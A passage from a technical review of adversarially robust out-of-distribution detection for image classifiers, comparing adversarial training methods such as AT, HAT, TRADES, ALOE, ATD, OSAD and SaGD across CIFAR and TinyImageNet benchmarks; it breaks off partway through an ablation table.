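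In an appendix, Azizmalayeri and colleagues average each score over six backbones and recommend OpenMax for CIFAR-10 and MD for CIFAR-100 as the best choices. Two of the six backbones were trained on outliers, so these recommendations may not hold for AT or HAT alone. The CIFAR-100 recommendation is wrong for AT, where RMD comes first in all four conditions.

### CIFAR-100

With a hundred classes, much less survives.

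| Backbone and score | Clean | In-distribution attack | Outlier attack | Double attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, MSP | 0.879 | 0.269 | 0.129 | 0.002 |
| ViT, MD | 0.951 | 0.053 | 0.279 | 0.000 |
| ViT, RMD | 0.915 | 0.365 | 0.361 | 0.037 |
| ViT, OpenMax | 0.907 | 0.086 | 0.166 | 0.001 |
| AT, MSP | 0.603 | 0.324 | 0.250 | 0.085 |
| AT, MD | 0.649 | 0.278 | 0.357 | 0.108 |
| AT, RMD | 0.700 | 0.366 | 0.363 | 0.136 |
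| AT, OpenMax | 0.650 | 0.319 | 0.350 | 0.132 |
| HAT, MSP | 0.612 | 0.393 | 0.335 | 0.176 |
| HAT, MD | 0.810 | 0.587 | 0.603 | 0.363 |
| HAT, RMD | 0.730 | 0.443 | 0.416 | 0.191 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.703 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.263 |

AT is below chance under every attack with every score. With RMD, its best score, it has practically the same AUROC under either single attack as the undefended transformer, and its clean AUROC is 0.2 lower. The undefended transformer is therefore the better choice for an operator who expects only single attacks.

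HAT with MD is the only combination above chance under a single attack. On clean images, it also beats the other HAT scores by 0.08 or more. Much of this lead comes from one outlier dataset, as the breakdown below shows.

### Half the budget

Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the attacks at 4/255. The clean AUROCs did not change, which indicates that these are the same networks, trained at 8/255 and now attacked with half that budget.

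| Backbone and score | CIFAR-10: in-distribution | CIFAR-10: outlier | CIFAR-10: double | CIFAR-100: in-distribution | CIFAR-100: outlier | CIFAR-100: double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, MSP | 0.573 | 0.564 | 0.394 | 0.416 | 0.375 | 0.226 |
| AT, MD | 0.603 | 0.650 | 0.473 | 0.454 | 0.495 | 0.310 |
| AT, RMD | 0.640 | 0.690 | 0.453 | 0.512 | 0.511 | 0.329 |
| AT, OpenMax | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.489 | 0.469 | 0.491 | 0.326 |
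| HAT, MSP | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.541 | 0.484 | 0.457 | 0.339 |
| HAT, MD | 0.691 | 0.688 | 0.579 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.596 |
| HAT, RMD | 0.740 | 0.764 | 0.573 | 0.579 | 0.562 | 0.402 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.633 | 0.587 | 0.586 | 0.464 |

On CIFAR-10, both backbones are now above chance with every score under single attacks, and HAT stays above chance even under a double attack. On CIFAR-100, AT reaches chance only with RMD, and HAT with MD is again the only combination that withstands a double attack.

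Halving the attacker's budget from 8/255 to 4/255 roughly halves the score shift on HAT, as it would for a linear score. With OpenMax on CIFAR-10, the shift falls from 0.63 to 0.31 for an in-distribution attack and from 0.54 to 0.27 for an outlier attack. On the transformer with MSP, the same two shifts fall only from 2.09 to 1.76 and from 2.91 to 2.54, so the first 4/255 of the budget causes most of the shift.

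The remark that a double attack effectively doubles the budget implies that a double attack at 4/255 should do as much harm as a single attack at 8/255. For HAT with OpenMax, the double attack gives an AUROC of 0.633, while the two single attacks at the larger budget give 0.613 and 0.648. The other HAT scores on CIFAR-10 agree to within about 0.03. The transformer does not follow this rule. With MSP, its AUROC is 0.013 under a double attack at 4/255, compared with 0.448 and 0.172 under the single attacks at 8/255.

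At the smaller budget, the ordinary transformer can do slightly better than AT. With MSP on CIFAR-10, its AUROC under an in-distribution attack is 0.578, against 0.573 for AT. But under an outlier attack, the ordinary transformer's AUROC falls to 0.280.

### TinyImageNet

Another test used TinyImageNet as the in-distribution data and the other seven datasets as outliers, with an attack budget of 4/255. No score on either robust backbone stayed above chance under any attack. HAT with MD came closest, at 0.498 under an in-distribution attack, 0.495 under an outlier attack and 0.309 under both. The best AT result under any attack was 0.313.

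AT had little ability to detect outliers even before any attack. Its clean AUROC was 0.557 with MSP, 0.536 with OpenMax, 0.522 with RMD and 0.397 with MD. The MD result means that a clean outlier was scored as more in-distribution than a TinyImageNet image more often than not. HAT's clean AUROC ranged from 0.563 with MSP to 0.710 with RMD, and the transformer's was above 0.9 with all four scores.

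Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of robust classification. At 8/255, accuracy under attack on TinyImageNet is below 20%, and they argue that detection cannot be much better than the classifier it relies on. This explanation is plausible and fits the ordering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet. But there are only three datasets, and they also differ in their images and number of classes.

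### What the averages hide

The breakdown by outlier dataset covers one score per backbone. For HAT, that score is OpenMax on CIFAR-10 and MD on CIFAR-100, both at 8/255. The four columns in each group are clean, in-distribution attack, outlier attack and double attack, in that order.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10: clean | In | Out | Double | CIFAR-100: clean | In | Out | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
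| MNIST | 0.750 | 0.538 | 0.669 | 0.452 | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.988 | 0.943 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.831 | 0.616 | 0.647 | 0.406 | 0.662 | 0.379 | 0.389 | 0.161 |
| Places365 | 0.847 | 0.641 | 0.678 | 0.438 | 0.780 | 0.521 | 0.524 | 0.253 |
| LSUN | 0.880 | 0.677 | 0.707 | 0.458 | 0.826 | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.292 |
| iSUN | 0.857 | 0.650 | 0.679 | 0.435 | 0.787 | 0.531 | 0.523 | 0.254 |
| Birds | 0.741 | 0.516 | 0.537 | 0.320 | 0.829 | 0.598 | 0.585 | 0.318 |
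| Flowers | 0.888 | 0.690 | 0.687 | 0.441 | 0.879 | 0.676 | 0.708 | 0.429 |
| COIL-100 | 0.776 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.367 | 0.723 | 0.444 | 0.525 | 0.254 |
| Average without MNIST | 0.831 | 0.623 | 0.645 | 0.409 | 0.784 | 0.533 | 0.548 | 0.280 |
| The other CIFAR set | 0.805 | 0.579 | 0.606 | 0.368 | 0.540 | 0.268 | 0.291 | 0.108 |

On CIFAR-100, MNIST is the only outlier dataset with a high AUROC under a double attack. Its digits are so far from the training photographs in HAT's feature space that the AUROC is still 0.943, while no other outlier dataset exceeds 0.429. Without MNIST, the average under a double attack falls from 0.363 to 0.280, and the averages under single attacks are only slightly above chance. When the outliers come from CIFAR-10, which resembles CIFAR-100 much more closely, the clean AUROC is only 0.540.

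Mirzaei and Mathis make a related complaint that averaging over this benchmark's outlier sets, which include MNIST, led to higher reported robustness, and they test on single pairs such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The complaint holds for HAT with MD on CIFAR-100 but not for HAT with OpenMax on CIFAR-10, where dropping MNIST changes each average by no more than about 0.01. HAT with OpenMax is also above chance on all eight datasets under both single attacks, so its modest success on CIFAR-10 does not depend on one easy dataset.

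On CIFAR-10, AT's average with OpenMax under an outlier attack is 0.508, which is slightly above chance only because of its 0.729 on MNIST. The average over the other seven datasets is 0.477, below chance.

MNIST can also lower an average. AT with RMD on CIFAR-100 has a clean AUROC of 0.411 on MNIST and between 0.723 and 0.776 on the other out-of-distribution datasets. The subtraction in RMD may cause this, because a digit far from every class is also far from the training data in general, so the two large distances partly cancel.

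Birds is an odd outlier set for CIFAR-10 because "bird" is one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and use the set to test outliers close to the training data. But a classifier that confidently labels a photograph of a sparrow as a bird is correct, so it is debatable whether to count the photograph as a missed outlier. In the CIFAR-10 results, HAT's AUROC is lowest on Birds, both on clean inputs and under all three attacks. The transformer with RMD also does worst on Birds, with a clean AUROC of 0.760, compared with more than 0.95 on each of the other seven sets.

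LSUN calls for some caution in the other direction. The code that Azizmalayeri and colleagues released uses a pre-resized version of LSUN. Resizing can leave traces in the pixels, and a detector may respond to those instead of the content. The experiment does not rule this out.

These figures also involve some selection, because for each backbone the breakdown shows the score with the best average across the four conditions on the test datasets. An operator would have to choose a score before seeing the outliers, and the best score for HAT differs between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

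### A closer control

The transformer is a poor control for adversarial training. Its architecture differs from that of the usual CIFAR networks, and vision transformers are usually pretrained on a much larger image collection. The drop in clean AUROC from 0.975 to 0.735 with MSP therefore combines the effect of adversarial training with the effect of using a different and probably weaker network.

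Mirzaei and Mathis provide a closer comparison, between a classifier with standard training and one with AT. They used a far stronger double attack at 8/255, with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. These are their results with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers:

| Score | Standard: clean | Standard: double attack | AT: clean | AT: double attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
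| MSP | 0.879 | 0.000 | 0.793 | 0.160 |
| MD | 0.885 | 0.043 | 0.814 | 0.256 |
| OpenMax | 0.864 | 0.000 | 0.824 | 0.278 |

AT now lowers the AUROC on clean images by 0.04 to 0.09, much less than the comparison with the transformer suggests. They also tested the same three scores on three more pairs: CIFAR-10 against SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 against SVHN, and CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. AT raised the AUROC under attack in all twelve comparisons, by 0.08 to 0.28. On clean images, the change ranged from a loss of 0.185 to a gain of 0.032.

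AT also looks better in this comparison than it did on the transformer, as measured by the ratio of shift to gap. For MD in the table above, the gap falls from 1.20 to 0.89 standard deviations and the combined shift of the double attack falls from 2.92 to 1.55, so the ratio drops from 2.4 to 1.7. Adversarial training therefore reduces the shift proportionally more than it reduces the gap between the two groups of scores. But the ratio is still well above 1, and none of the twelve AT results under attack exceeds 0.278.

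Mirzaei and Mathis did not attack one side at a time in this comparison, so we cannot tell from it how much of AT's single-attack AUROC of around 0.5 on CIFAR-10 a matched ordinary network would also have had.

### Ten attack steps

A weak attack makes any defence look better than it is, and the AT and HAT scores were tested with only ten attack steps from one random start. On TinyImageNet the transformer was attacked with 100 steps, which tilts that comparison in favour of the robust backbones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked HAT on CIFAR-10 with 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 steps to check the effect, but their plot does not include AT. They write in the text that ten steps are enough for HAT, but in the plot's caption that all the methods shown reach a stable AUROC after 50. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found in tests of their own detector that the attack's strength levelled off at around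 40 steps. The reported AUROCs for HAT may therefore be slightly too high.

For AT, there is indirect evidence that the short attack did not overstate robustness by much. With OpenMax and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.160 under their ten-step double attack. Mirzaei and Mathis measured 0.278 for the same score, datasets and budget under 1,000 steps. More steps cannot explain a higher AUROC, so the two AT networks must differ in some other way, and that difference outweighs the effect of the extra 990 steps. Two networks trained by nominally the same recipe can thus differ in AUROC by more than 0.1 under attack, about the gap between the best and worst detection scores on either robust backbone.

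## Tests with other attacks, norms and scores

The 2022 evidence that adversarial training gives weak protection comes from attacks in a single norm, mostly with ten steps, and from a comparison with an undefended network of a different architecture. Other groups have also trained classifiers adversarially without outliers, usually as baselines for their own methods, and attacked them under different conditions.

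### Early tests

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tried to steer outliers into chosen classes. For each image they picked one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random and ran PGD for 100 steps or more at 8/255. The attack succeeded if the network then predicted that class. These are the results for an adversarially trained wide residual network:

| Starting images | Success rate | Mean confidence, clean | Mean confidence after a successful attack |
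|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 22.9% | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| VOC12 (photographs of objects) | 54.9% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Photographs from the internet | 46.3% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| MNIST | 5.1% | 0.81 | 0.60 |

On an ordinary network of the same architecture, the attack succeeded almost every time, whether it started from an outlier or a CIFAR-10 image. Adversarial training therefore also protected outlier photographs, but only about half of them.

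Sehwag and colleagues conclude that robust training is largely ineffective against such attacks. That seems too strong for this network, because it is less confident about a clean ImageNet photograph than about a clean CIFAR-10 image, so the attack has less confidence to overcome when it starts from the outlier. With the least likely class as the target, the success rate was 4.9% from ImageNet and 5.1% from CIFAR-10, although it was still 11% to 12% from the other two photograph collections. Their MNIST results do support their conclusion. On a network adversarially trained on digits, with a budget of 0.3, the success rate was 1.5% from digits and 97.6% from CIFAR-10 photographs.

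The success rate of an attack on a classifier does not directly measure detection performance. The successful ImageNet attacks reached a mean confidence of 0.78, below the 0.93 of clean CIFAR-10 images, so an MSP threshold might have caught many of them. But an attacker who only wants to evade the detector can pick whichever class is easiest to reach.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, used a double attack on the score itself, at only 1/255. With MSP on CIFAR-10, the attack lowered an ordinary network's AUROC from 0.916 to 0.103 and an adversarially trained network's from 0.872 to 0.667. The adversarially trained network's AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.413 on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.987 to 0.948 on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

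The detector could be useless at a strict threshold even where its AUROC looked tolerable. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's FPR95 was 67% on clean images and 98% under attack. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues proposed ALOE, which adds perturbed outliers to adversarial training and teaches the network to give them uniform probabilities.

### Attacks in the ℓ2 norm

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) includes a control that the 2022 experiments lacked. Augustin, Meinke and Hein trained ordinary and adversarially trained networks with the same architecture and hyperparameters. They then attacked only the outliers, using an adaptive version of PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, and used MSP as the detection score.

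They limited the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. Changing each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. They allowed the attacker a length of 1.0, which is 4.6/255 per value if spread evenly, but the attacker can instead change a few pixels by much more. In training they used smaller limits of 0.25 and 0.5. The last row of the table is for restricted ImageNet, which groups larger photographs into nine broad classes. There the training limits were 1.75 and 3.5, and the attack limit was 7.

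| In-distribution data | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Smaller radius: clean | Smaller radius: attacked | Larger radius: clean | Larger radius: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.942 | 0.016 | 0.927 | 0.420 | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| SVHN | 0.969 | 0.085 | 0.970 | 0.483 | 0.910 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.840 | 0.004 | 0.794 | 0.248 | 0.756 | 0.299 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.929 | 0.000 | 0.858 | 0.179 | 0.838 | 0.389 |

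Each figure is an average over five or six outlier sets. Adversarial training made a large difference under the outlier attack on all four datasets, even though the attack radius was at least twice the training radius. In the linear model, the larger radius on CIFAR-10 reduced the gap between the two groups of scores by about a fifth, from 1.57 to 1.22 standard deviations, and the attacker's shift by almost three quarters, from 3.7 to 1.0.

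The remaining protection is modest. The CIFAR-10 average includes two kinds of artificial noise. The attacked AUROC is 0.536 over the four sets of real photographs, and 0.485 with CIFAR-100 as the outliers.

In these experiments, one unusual outlier set, uniform noise, also had a large effect on the average AUROC. A publicly available network from Mądry's group, adversarially trained at the same radius of 0.5, averaged a clean AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.889 for Augustin and colleagues' network. They attribute the difference to their heavier data augmentation. Almost all of it comes from uniform noise, on which the public network scored 0.461 and theirs 0.832. Without that set, the averages are 0.889 and 0.901.

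The training settings affected AUROC more than the choice between standard adversarial training and TRADES did. In the same training framework, standard adversarial training had an AUROC of 0.889 on clean images and 0.574 under attack, while TRADES had 0.888 and 0.566. A second TRADES network, trained with the settings from the official code, had 0.818 and 0.499.

### TRADES with the GEN score

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at 8/255. They scored it with GEN and attacked it with 40 PGD steps at the same budget. They compared it with several detectors, including ALOE and ATD, which both train on outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed ATD in 2022. It feeds a robust classifier's features to a discriminator, a second network that learns from real and generated outliers to distinguish in-distribution images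 from out-of-distribution ones.

| Outliers | TRADES: clean | In | Out | Double | ALOE: clean | Double | ATD: clean | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.573 | 0.586 | 0.445 | 0.738 | 0.319 | 0.801 | 0.350 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.770 | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.785 | 0.358 | 0.863 | 0.406 |
| SVHN | 0.801 | 0.647 | 0.673 | 0.518 | 0.798 | 0.351 | 0.866 | 0.376 |
| Textures | 0.737 | 0.589 | 0.630 | 0.481 | 0.766 | 0.356 | 0.899 | 0.460 |
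| Places365 | 0.781 | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.492 | 0.796 | 0.359 | 0.855 | 0.388 |
| MNIST | 0.516 | 0.383 | 0.459 | 0.336 | 0.708 | 0.414 | 0.996 | 0.955 |
| Average without MNIST | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.634 | 0.486 | 0.776 | 0.349 | 0.857 | 0.396 |

Outside MNIST, TRADES stays above chance under both single attacks and close to chance under the double attack. On CIFAR-100 outliers, its clean AUROC is lower than the 0.805 that HAT with OpenMax reached in 2022, but its AUROC under the double attack is higher (0.445 against 0.368), even though TRADES faced a longer attack. It would still be a poor filter, because its FPR95 on these outliers is 72% on clean images, 82% under the outlier attack and 89% under the double attack.

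Detection fails on MNIST mainly because clean digits already score about as high as CIFAR-10 images. The digits' scores are hard to raise further, and the outlier attack lowers the AUROC only from 0.516 to 0.459. This is a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 for the average of the other five sets. In tests on the network of Sehwag and colleagues, digits were also by far the hardest images to steer into another class, and the network was more confident about clean digits than about any other kind of outlier.

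The single MNIST figure may be unreliable. Lyons Keenan and colleagues dropped MNIST from their CIFAR-100 experiments because results on it varied so much between training runs. They also suspect that ATD's near-perfect result comes from overfitting to a simple dataset.

### A detector without outliers beats two that train on them

On all five sets other than MNIST, ALOE does worse than TRADES under every attack. Its average AUROC under the outlier attack is 0.578, against 0.634 for TRADES. These results count against the view of Azizmalayeri and colleagues that adversarial training without outliers protects only the known classes. If they were right, ALOE should do better than TRADES, especially when the attacker perturbs outliers.

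OSAD also trains without outliers, and it adds layers that remove noise from the features. Its average under the double attack is 0.393, higher than ALOE's and nearly equal to ATD's.

ATD's case is more mixed. It beats TRADES on clean images, and on four of the five sets under the outlier attack, but loses on all five under the double attack. Converting the averages without MNIST into standard deviations, as in the previous section, shows why:

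| Detector | Clean gap | Shift, in-distribution attack | Shift, outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| ALOE | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| ATD | 1.07 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

ATD starts with a wider gap than TRADES, but its scores move further under attack. After the outlier attack, ATD has 0.44 of its gap left and TRADES has 0.34. The in-distribution attack then removes about twice as much from ATD as from TRADES, so TRADES ends with more of its gap left.

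TRADES's lead over ATD also depends on the measure and the choice of datasets. By FPR95 under the double attack, ATD does better than TRADES on SVHN and Textures. Including MNIST raises ATD's average AUROC under this attack to 0.489, above TRADES at 0.461. TRADES does better than ALOE by either measure on all five sets, and its averages are still better when MNIST is included.

### Which explanations the data can separate

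**The score and the attack.** Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored both TRADES and ALOE with GEN and attacked both in the same way, so neither a better score nor a weaker attack explains that difference. They did not attack GEN itself. For an outlier, the attack maximises

$$\log\sum_k e^{f_k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. This is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output, and it grows as the output moves away from uniform.

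The substitute fits GEN better than it fits MSP. Suppose one output gives two classes 0.5 each and the other eight about $10^{-8}$, while a second gives one class 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each. The substitute is higher for the first output (14.9 against 4.2), and so is GEN with $\gamma=0.1$ (−3.0 against −6.5), but MSP is higher for the second. Even a good substitute can miss the worst perturbation, so the AUROCs for TRADES and ALOE may be somewhat too high. ATD had no such advantage because the attack targeted its discriminator's output directly, and this difference could explain part of TRADES's lead over ATD.

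Chen and colleagues trained ALOE with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a vast collection from the web, while the 2025 comparison used TIN597, a set of small photographs from a standard detection benchmark. A less useful outlier set can be at most part of the reason that ALOE's clean AUROC is barely higher than that of TRADES in the comparison, because TIN597 helped another method much more. Lyons Keenan and colleagues extended the TRADES loss to perturbed outliers from TIN597, as a stripped-down version of their own method, HALO. This raised the average AUROC over all six test sets from 0.719 to 0.902 on clean images and from 0.463 to 0.588 under the double attack. The network, the score, the attack and the weight on stability were the same, and accuracy under a classifier attack differed by no more than a percentage point.

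**The training recipe.** The remaining possible explanations are ALOE's loss, which lacks the separate stability term of TRADES, and its loss weights, which may not suit the larger budget. The original ALOE experiments used a budget of 1/255 and an outlier term weight of 0.5. The extended TRADES loss used a weight of 2, and in tests of HALO a higher weight improved AUROC in every setting. These details could easily matter, but the comparison does not vary them one at a time. It also lacks the most useful control, ALOE's loss without the outlier term.

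Chen et al. and Augustin et al. did run that control. The table lists their results beside those for the extended TRADES loss. Augustin et al.'s method, RATIO, has the same objective as ALOE but uses the ℓ2 norm.

| Source and attack | In-distribution data | Without outliers: clean | Without outliers: attacked | With outliers: clean | With outliers: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, double attack, ℓ∞ 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.983 | 0.913 |
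| Augustin, outlier attack, ℓ2 1.0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.889 | 0.574 | 0.956 | 0.836 |
| Lyons Keenan, double attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.719 | 0.463 | 0.902 | 0.588 |
| Chen, double attack, ℓ∞ 1/255 | CIFAR-100 | 0.718 | 0.413 | 0.837 | 0.612 |
| Augustin, outlier attack, ℓ2 1.0 | CIFAR-100 | 0.756 | 0.299 | 0.870 | 0.555 |
| Lyons Keenan, double attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | 0.695 | 0.300 | 0.772 | 0.267 |

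Adding outliers to an otherwise similar recipe helped under attack in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, CIFAR-100 at 8/255, it improved clean detection but made the double attack more damaging. RATIO's advantage is somewhat inflated because it trained on outliers perturbed by up to 1.0, the test radius, while the baseline in the table trained with perturbations of at most 0.5. TRADES beat ALOE, probably more because the ALOE recipe at 8/255 was weak than because outliers are harmful in general.

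ATD depends on the robust classifier that supplies its features. In the main comparison, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained this classifier without extra data, to compare all the methods fairly. When they retrained it for longer with 500,000 extra images that another classifier had given CIFAR-10 labels, ATD's AUROC under the double attack rose to between 0.447 and 0.559 on the five sets. This was higher than TRADES on every set, though only by 0.002 on CIFAR-100. They did not retrain TRADES with the extra images, so the comparison, which had been unfair to ATD, now favours it.

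### Other in-distribution datasets

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, TRADES again does best under the double attack. Its average AUROC over five outlier sets is 0.324, compared with 0.279 for ALOE and 0.277 for ATD. All three are far below chance, so this advantage has little practical value. Under single attacks, TRADES is close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.473 when the attacker perturbs in-distribution images and 0.487 when the attacker perturbs outliers.

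On TinyImageNet, with training and attacks at 2/255 and MSP as the score, ALOE has a higher AUROC than TRADES under the double attack, 0.322 against 0.288. This is mostly because in-distribution and OOD scores overlap. ALOE's clean AUROC is 0.562, against 0.647 for TRADES, and the attacker's combined shift is about four times the clean gap for ALOE and two and a half times for TRADES.

Detection is much easier on traffic signs. With GTSRB as the in-distribution data, Textures as the outliers, MSP as the score and all attacks at 8/255, TRADES has an AUROC of 0.938 on clean images, 0.827 under the in-distribution attack, 0.762 under the outlier attack and 0.595 under the double attack. An ordinary network trained on unperturbed outliers falls from 0.988 on clean images to 0.004 under the double attack. ALOE is slightly worse than TRADES in all four conditions. ATD is better than TRADES in all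 four and has an AUROC of 0.810 under the double attack, so even on this easier dataset TRADES does not match the best detectors that train on outliers.

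## Defences tested with attacks on the classifier

Two defences that train adversarially without outliers have much better reported detection under attack than the plain robust classifiers. Open-set adversarial defence (OSAD) adds components that are meant to clean and enrich the features. Sharpness-aware Geometric Defense (SaGD) changes the shape of the feature space, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 stays near 0.95 under PGD. The attacks on OSAD targeted the predicted class rather than the detection score, and the evidence suggests that the attacks on SaGD did too. If so, neither result shows that a backbone can be robust without outliers.

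### OSAD

In *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020), Shao, Perera and colleagues studied open-set recognition, a form of OOD detection in which the outliers come from classes left out of training. For CIFAR-10, they trained the network on six classes and used the other four as outliers.

Their network is a ResNet-18 with a denoising layer after each of its four main blocks. This layer replaces the feature vector $m_i$ at each position of the feature map with a weighted average over all positions,

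$$g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j w(m_i, m_j)\, m_j,$$

where $w$ is large for similar vectors and $N$ normalises the weights. Noise that differs from place to place partly averages out, while patterns that recur across the image survive.

The training loss has three terms. The first is ordinary adversarial training on the known classes. The second trains a decoder to reconstruct the clean image from the features of the perturbed one. Shao and colleagues reason that a classifier keeps only the information that separates its known classes, while a network that must reconstruct the image has to keep more, some of which may help to recognise an unknown class. The third trains the network to predict whether an image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees before it was perturbed, which requires the network to represent the object's structure. At test time, OpenMax computes the score.

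Under a single-step attack, OSAD had an AUROC of 0.791, close to an ordinary network's 0.812 on clean images. Under PGD, its AUROC was 0.706. In the ablation, also run under attack, most of the improvement came from adversarial training, which alone raised the AUROC from an ordinary network's 0.459 to 0.661. All the additions together raised it to 0.696.

Shao and colleagues perturbed both the known images and the outliers, using five PGD steps that maximised the classification loss. For known images they used the true label. Outliers have no true label, so they used the class that the network predicted before the attack. This choice probably helped the defence, because maximising the loss on the predicted class makes the network less confident in that class, and an outlier with lower confidence is easier to detect.

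### The 2022 re-test

Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared attacks on the classifier with attacks on the detection score. They trained OSAD on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, ran each attack at 8/255, and measured both accuracy and detection each time. They did the same with ATD, their own detector.

| Detector | Accuracy, classifier attack | Accuracy, detector attack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, classifier attack | AUROC, detector attack |
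|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | 0.419 | 0.777 | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.544 |
| ATD | 0.622 | 0.847 | 0.943 | 0.918 | 0.837 |

The classifier attack greatly reduced OSAD's classification accuracy but barely reduced its detection performance. It shifted OSAD's detection scores by about 0.05 standard deviations of the score difference, the unit used in the earlier sections, while the detector attack shifted them by 0.83.

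The problem is worse than the 0.544 suggests. That figure equals the AUROC that Azizmalayeri and colleagues report elsewhere for an attack on the in-distribution images alone, so the outliers were evidently not attacked. When both the in-distribution images and the outliers were attacked, as in Shao and colleagues' original test, OSAD's AUROC was 0.251. It would be 0.208 without MNIST, one of the eight outlier datasets.

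OSAD's additions contribute little to detection. On CIFAR-10 with OpenMax, OSAD scored 0.02 to 0.08 higher than standard adversarial training in each condition, but it was slightly worse with MSP, and HAT beat it under every attack. On CIFAR-100 with OpenMax, OSAD and standard adversarial training scored within 0.02 of each other in every condition.

It is not entirely clear which version of OSAD was tested. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, introduced "dual-attentive" denoising layers and a second network that learns from clean images and exchanges knowledge with the first. Azizmalayeri and colleagues mention the dual-attentive layers in their description of OSAD, so they may have tested the later design.

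### Why the two gradients differ

For an image with true label $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is

$$\nabla_f L = p - e_y,$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere. A classifier attack follows this gradient. It lowers the logit of the true class and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so it mostly promotes the runner-up.

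An in-distribution attack on MSP lowers the probability of the currently predicted class $c$, and its direction is $p - e_c$. While the prediction is correct, $c = y$ and this attack is identical to the attack on the classifier. Once the predicted class changes, the classifier attack keeps raising the new class's probability, while the MSP attack lowers it.

With two classes, MSP depends only on the margin $m$, the true class's logit minus the other's. Suppose an image starts at $m = 3$.

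| How far the attack can move the margin | Clean MSP | After classifier attack | After detector attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 (wrong label) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In the first row, the classifier attack moves the image to $m = -3$. The label becomes wrong, but the confidence, and so the detector's score, stays the same. The detector attack stops at the boundary. In the second row, the network is robust enough that neither attack reaches the boundary, and they do equal damage. A classifier attack is therefore a poor test of MSP only for the images whose labels it changes. Under the classifier attack, OSAD mislabelled 58% of the images.

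For outliers, attacks on the classifier and on the detector move the score in opposite directions from the first step. Suppose an outlier has a margin of 1 in favour of its predicted class and each attack moves that margin by 1. An attack on the predicted class, like that of Shao and colleagues, lowers the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 0.73 to 0.50, while a detector attack raises it from 0.73 to 0.88.

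With other scores, the gradient of the score can differ even more from the gradient used to attack the classifier. The energy score changes when all the logits shift by the same amount, while the class probabilities do not. The classifier attack's gradient in logit space, $p - e_y$, has entries that sum to zero, so it has no component in the direction of this shift. With OpenMax, an image whose output moves towards the average output of a wrong class does not necessarily look unknown.

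### SaGD

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, combined adversarial training with two kinds of embedding. One places each image on a hypersphere, where the loss pulls it towards a prototype of its class and pushes the prototypes apart. The other places it in hyperbolic space, which is negatively curved and suits hierarchies, and uses a contrastive loss to gather images of the same class. A cross-entropy term keeps the network useful as a classifier.

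Li and colleagues made the adversarial images with the Jitter attack, which rescales the logits, adds noise to the resulting probabilities, and maximises their distance from the correct answer. They also trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each update, this method moves the *weights* a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, then uses the gradient from that point. The network settles in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

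The detection score is the distance from an image's normalised embedding $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour $z_{(k)}$ among the training embeddings:

$$d(x) = \|z(x) - z_{(k)}\|_2$$

A large distance indicates an outlier. Averaged over six outlier datasets, SaGD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.958 on clean images to 0.947 under PGD at 8/255, and its FPR95 rose from 22% to 29%.

The ablation separates the components. The last column averages the clean condition and five attacks.

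| Embedding | Flat-minimum optimisation | Adversarial training | Clean | PGD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere | No | No | 0.884 | 0.769 | 0.784 |
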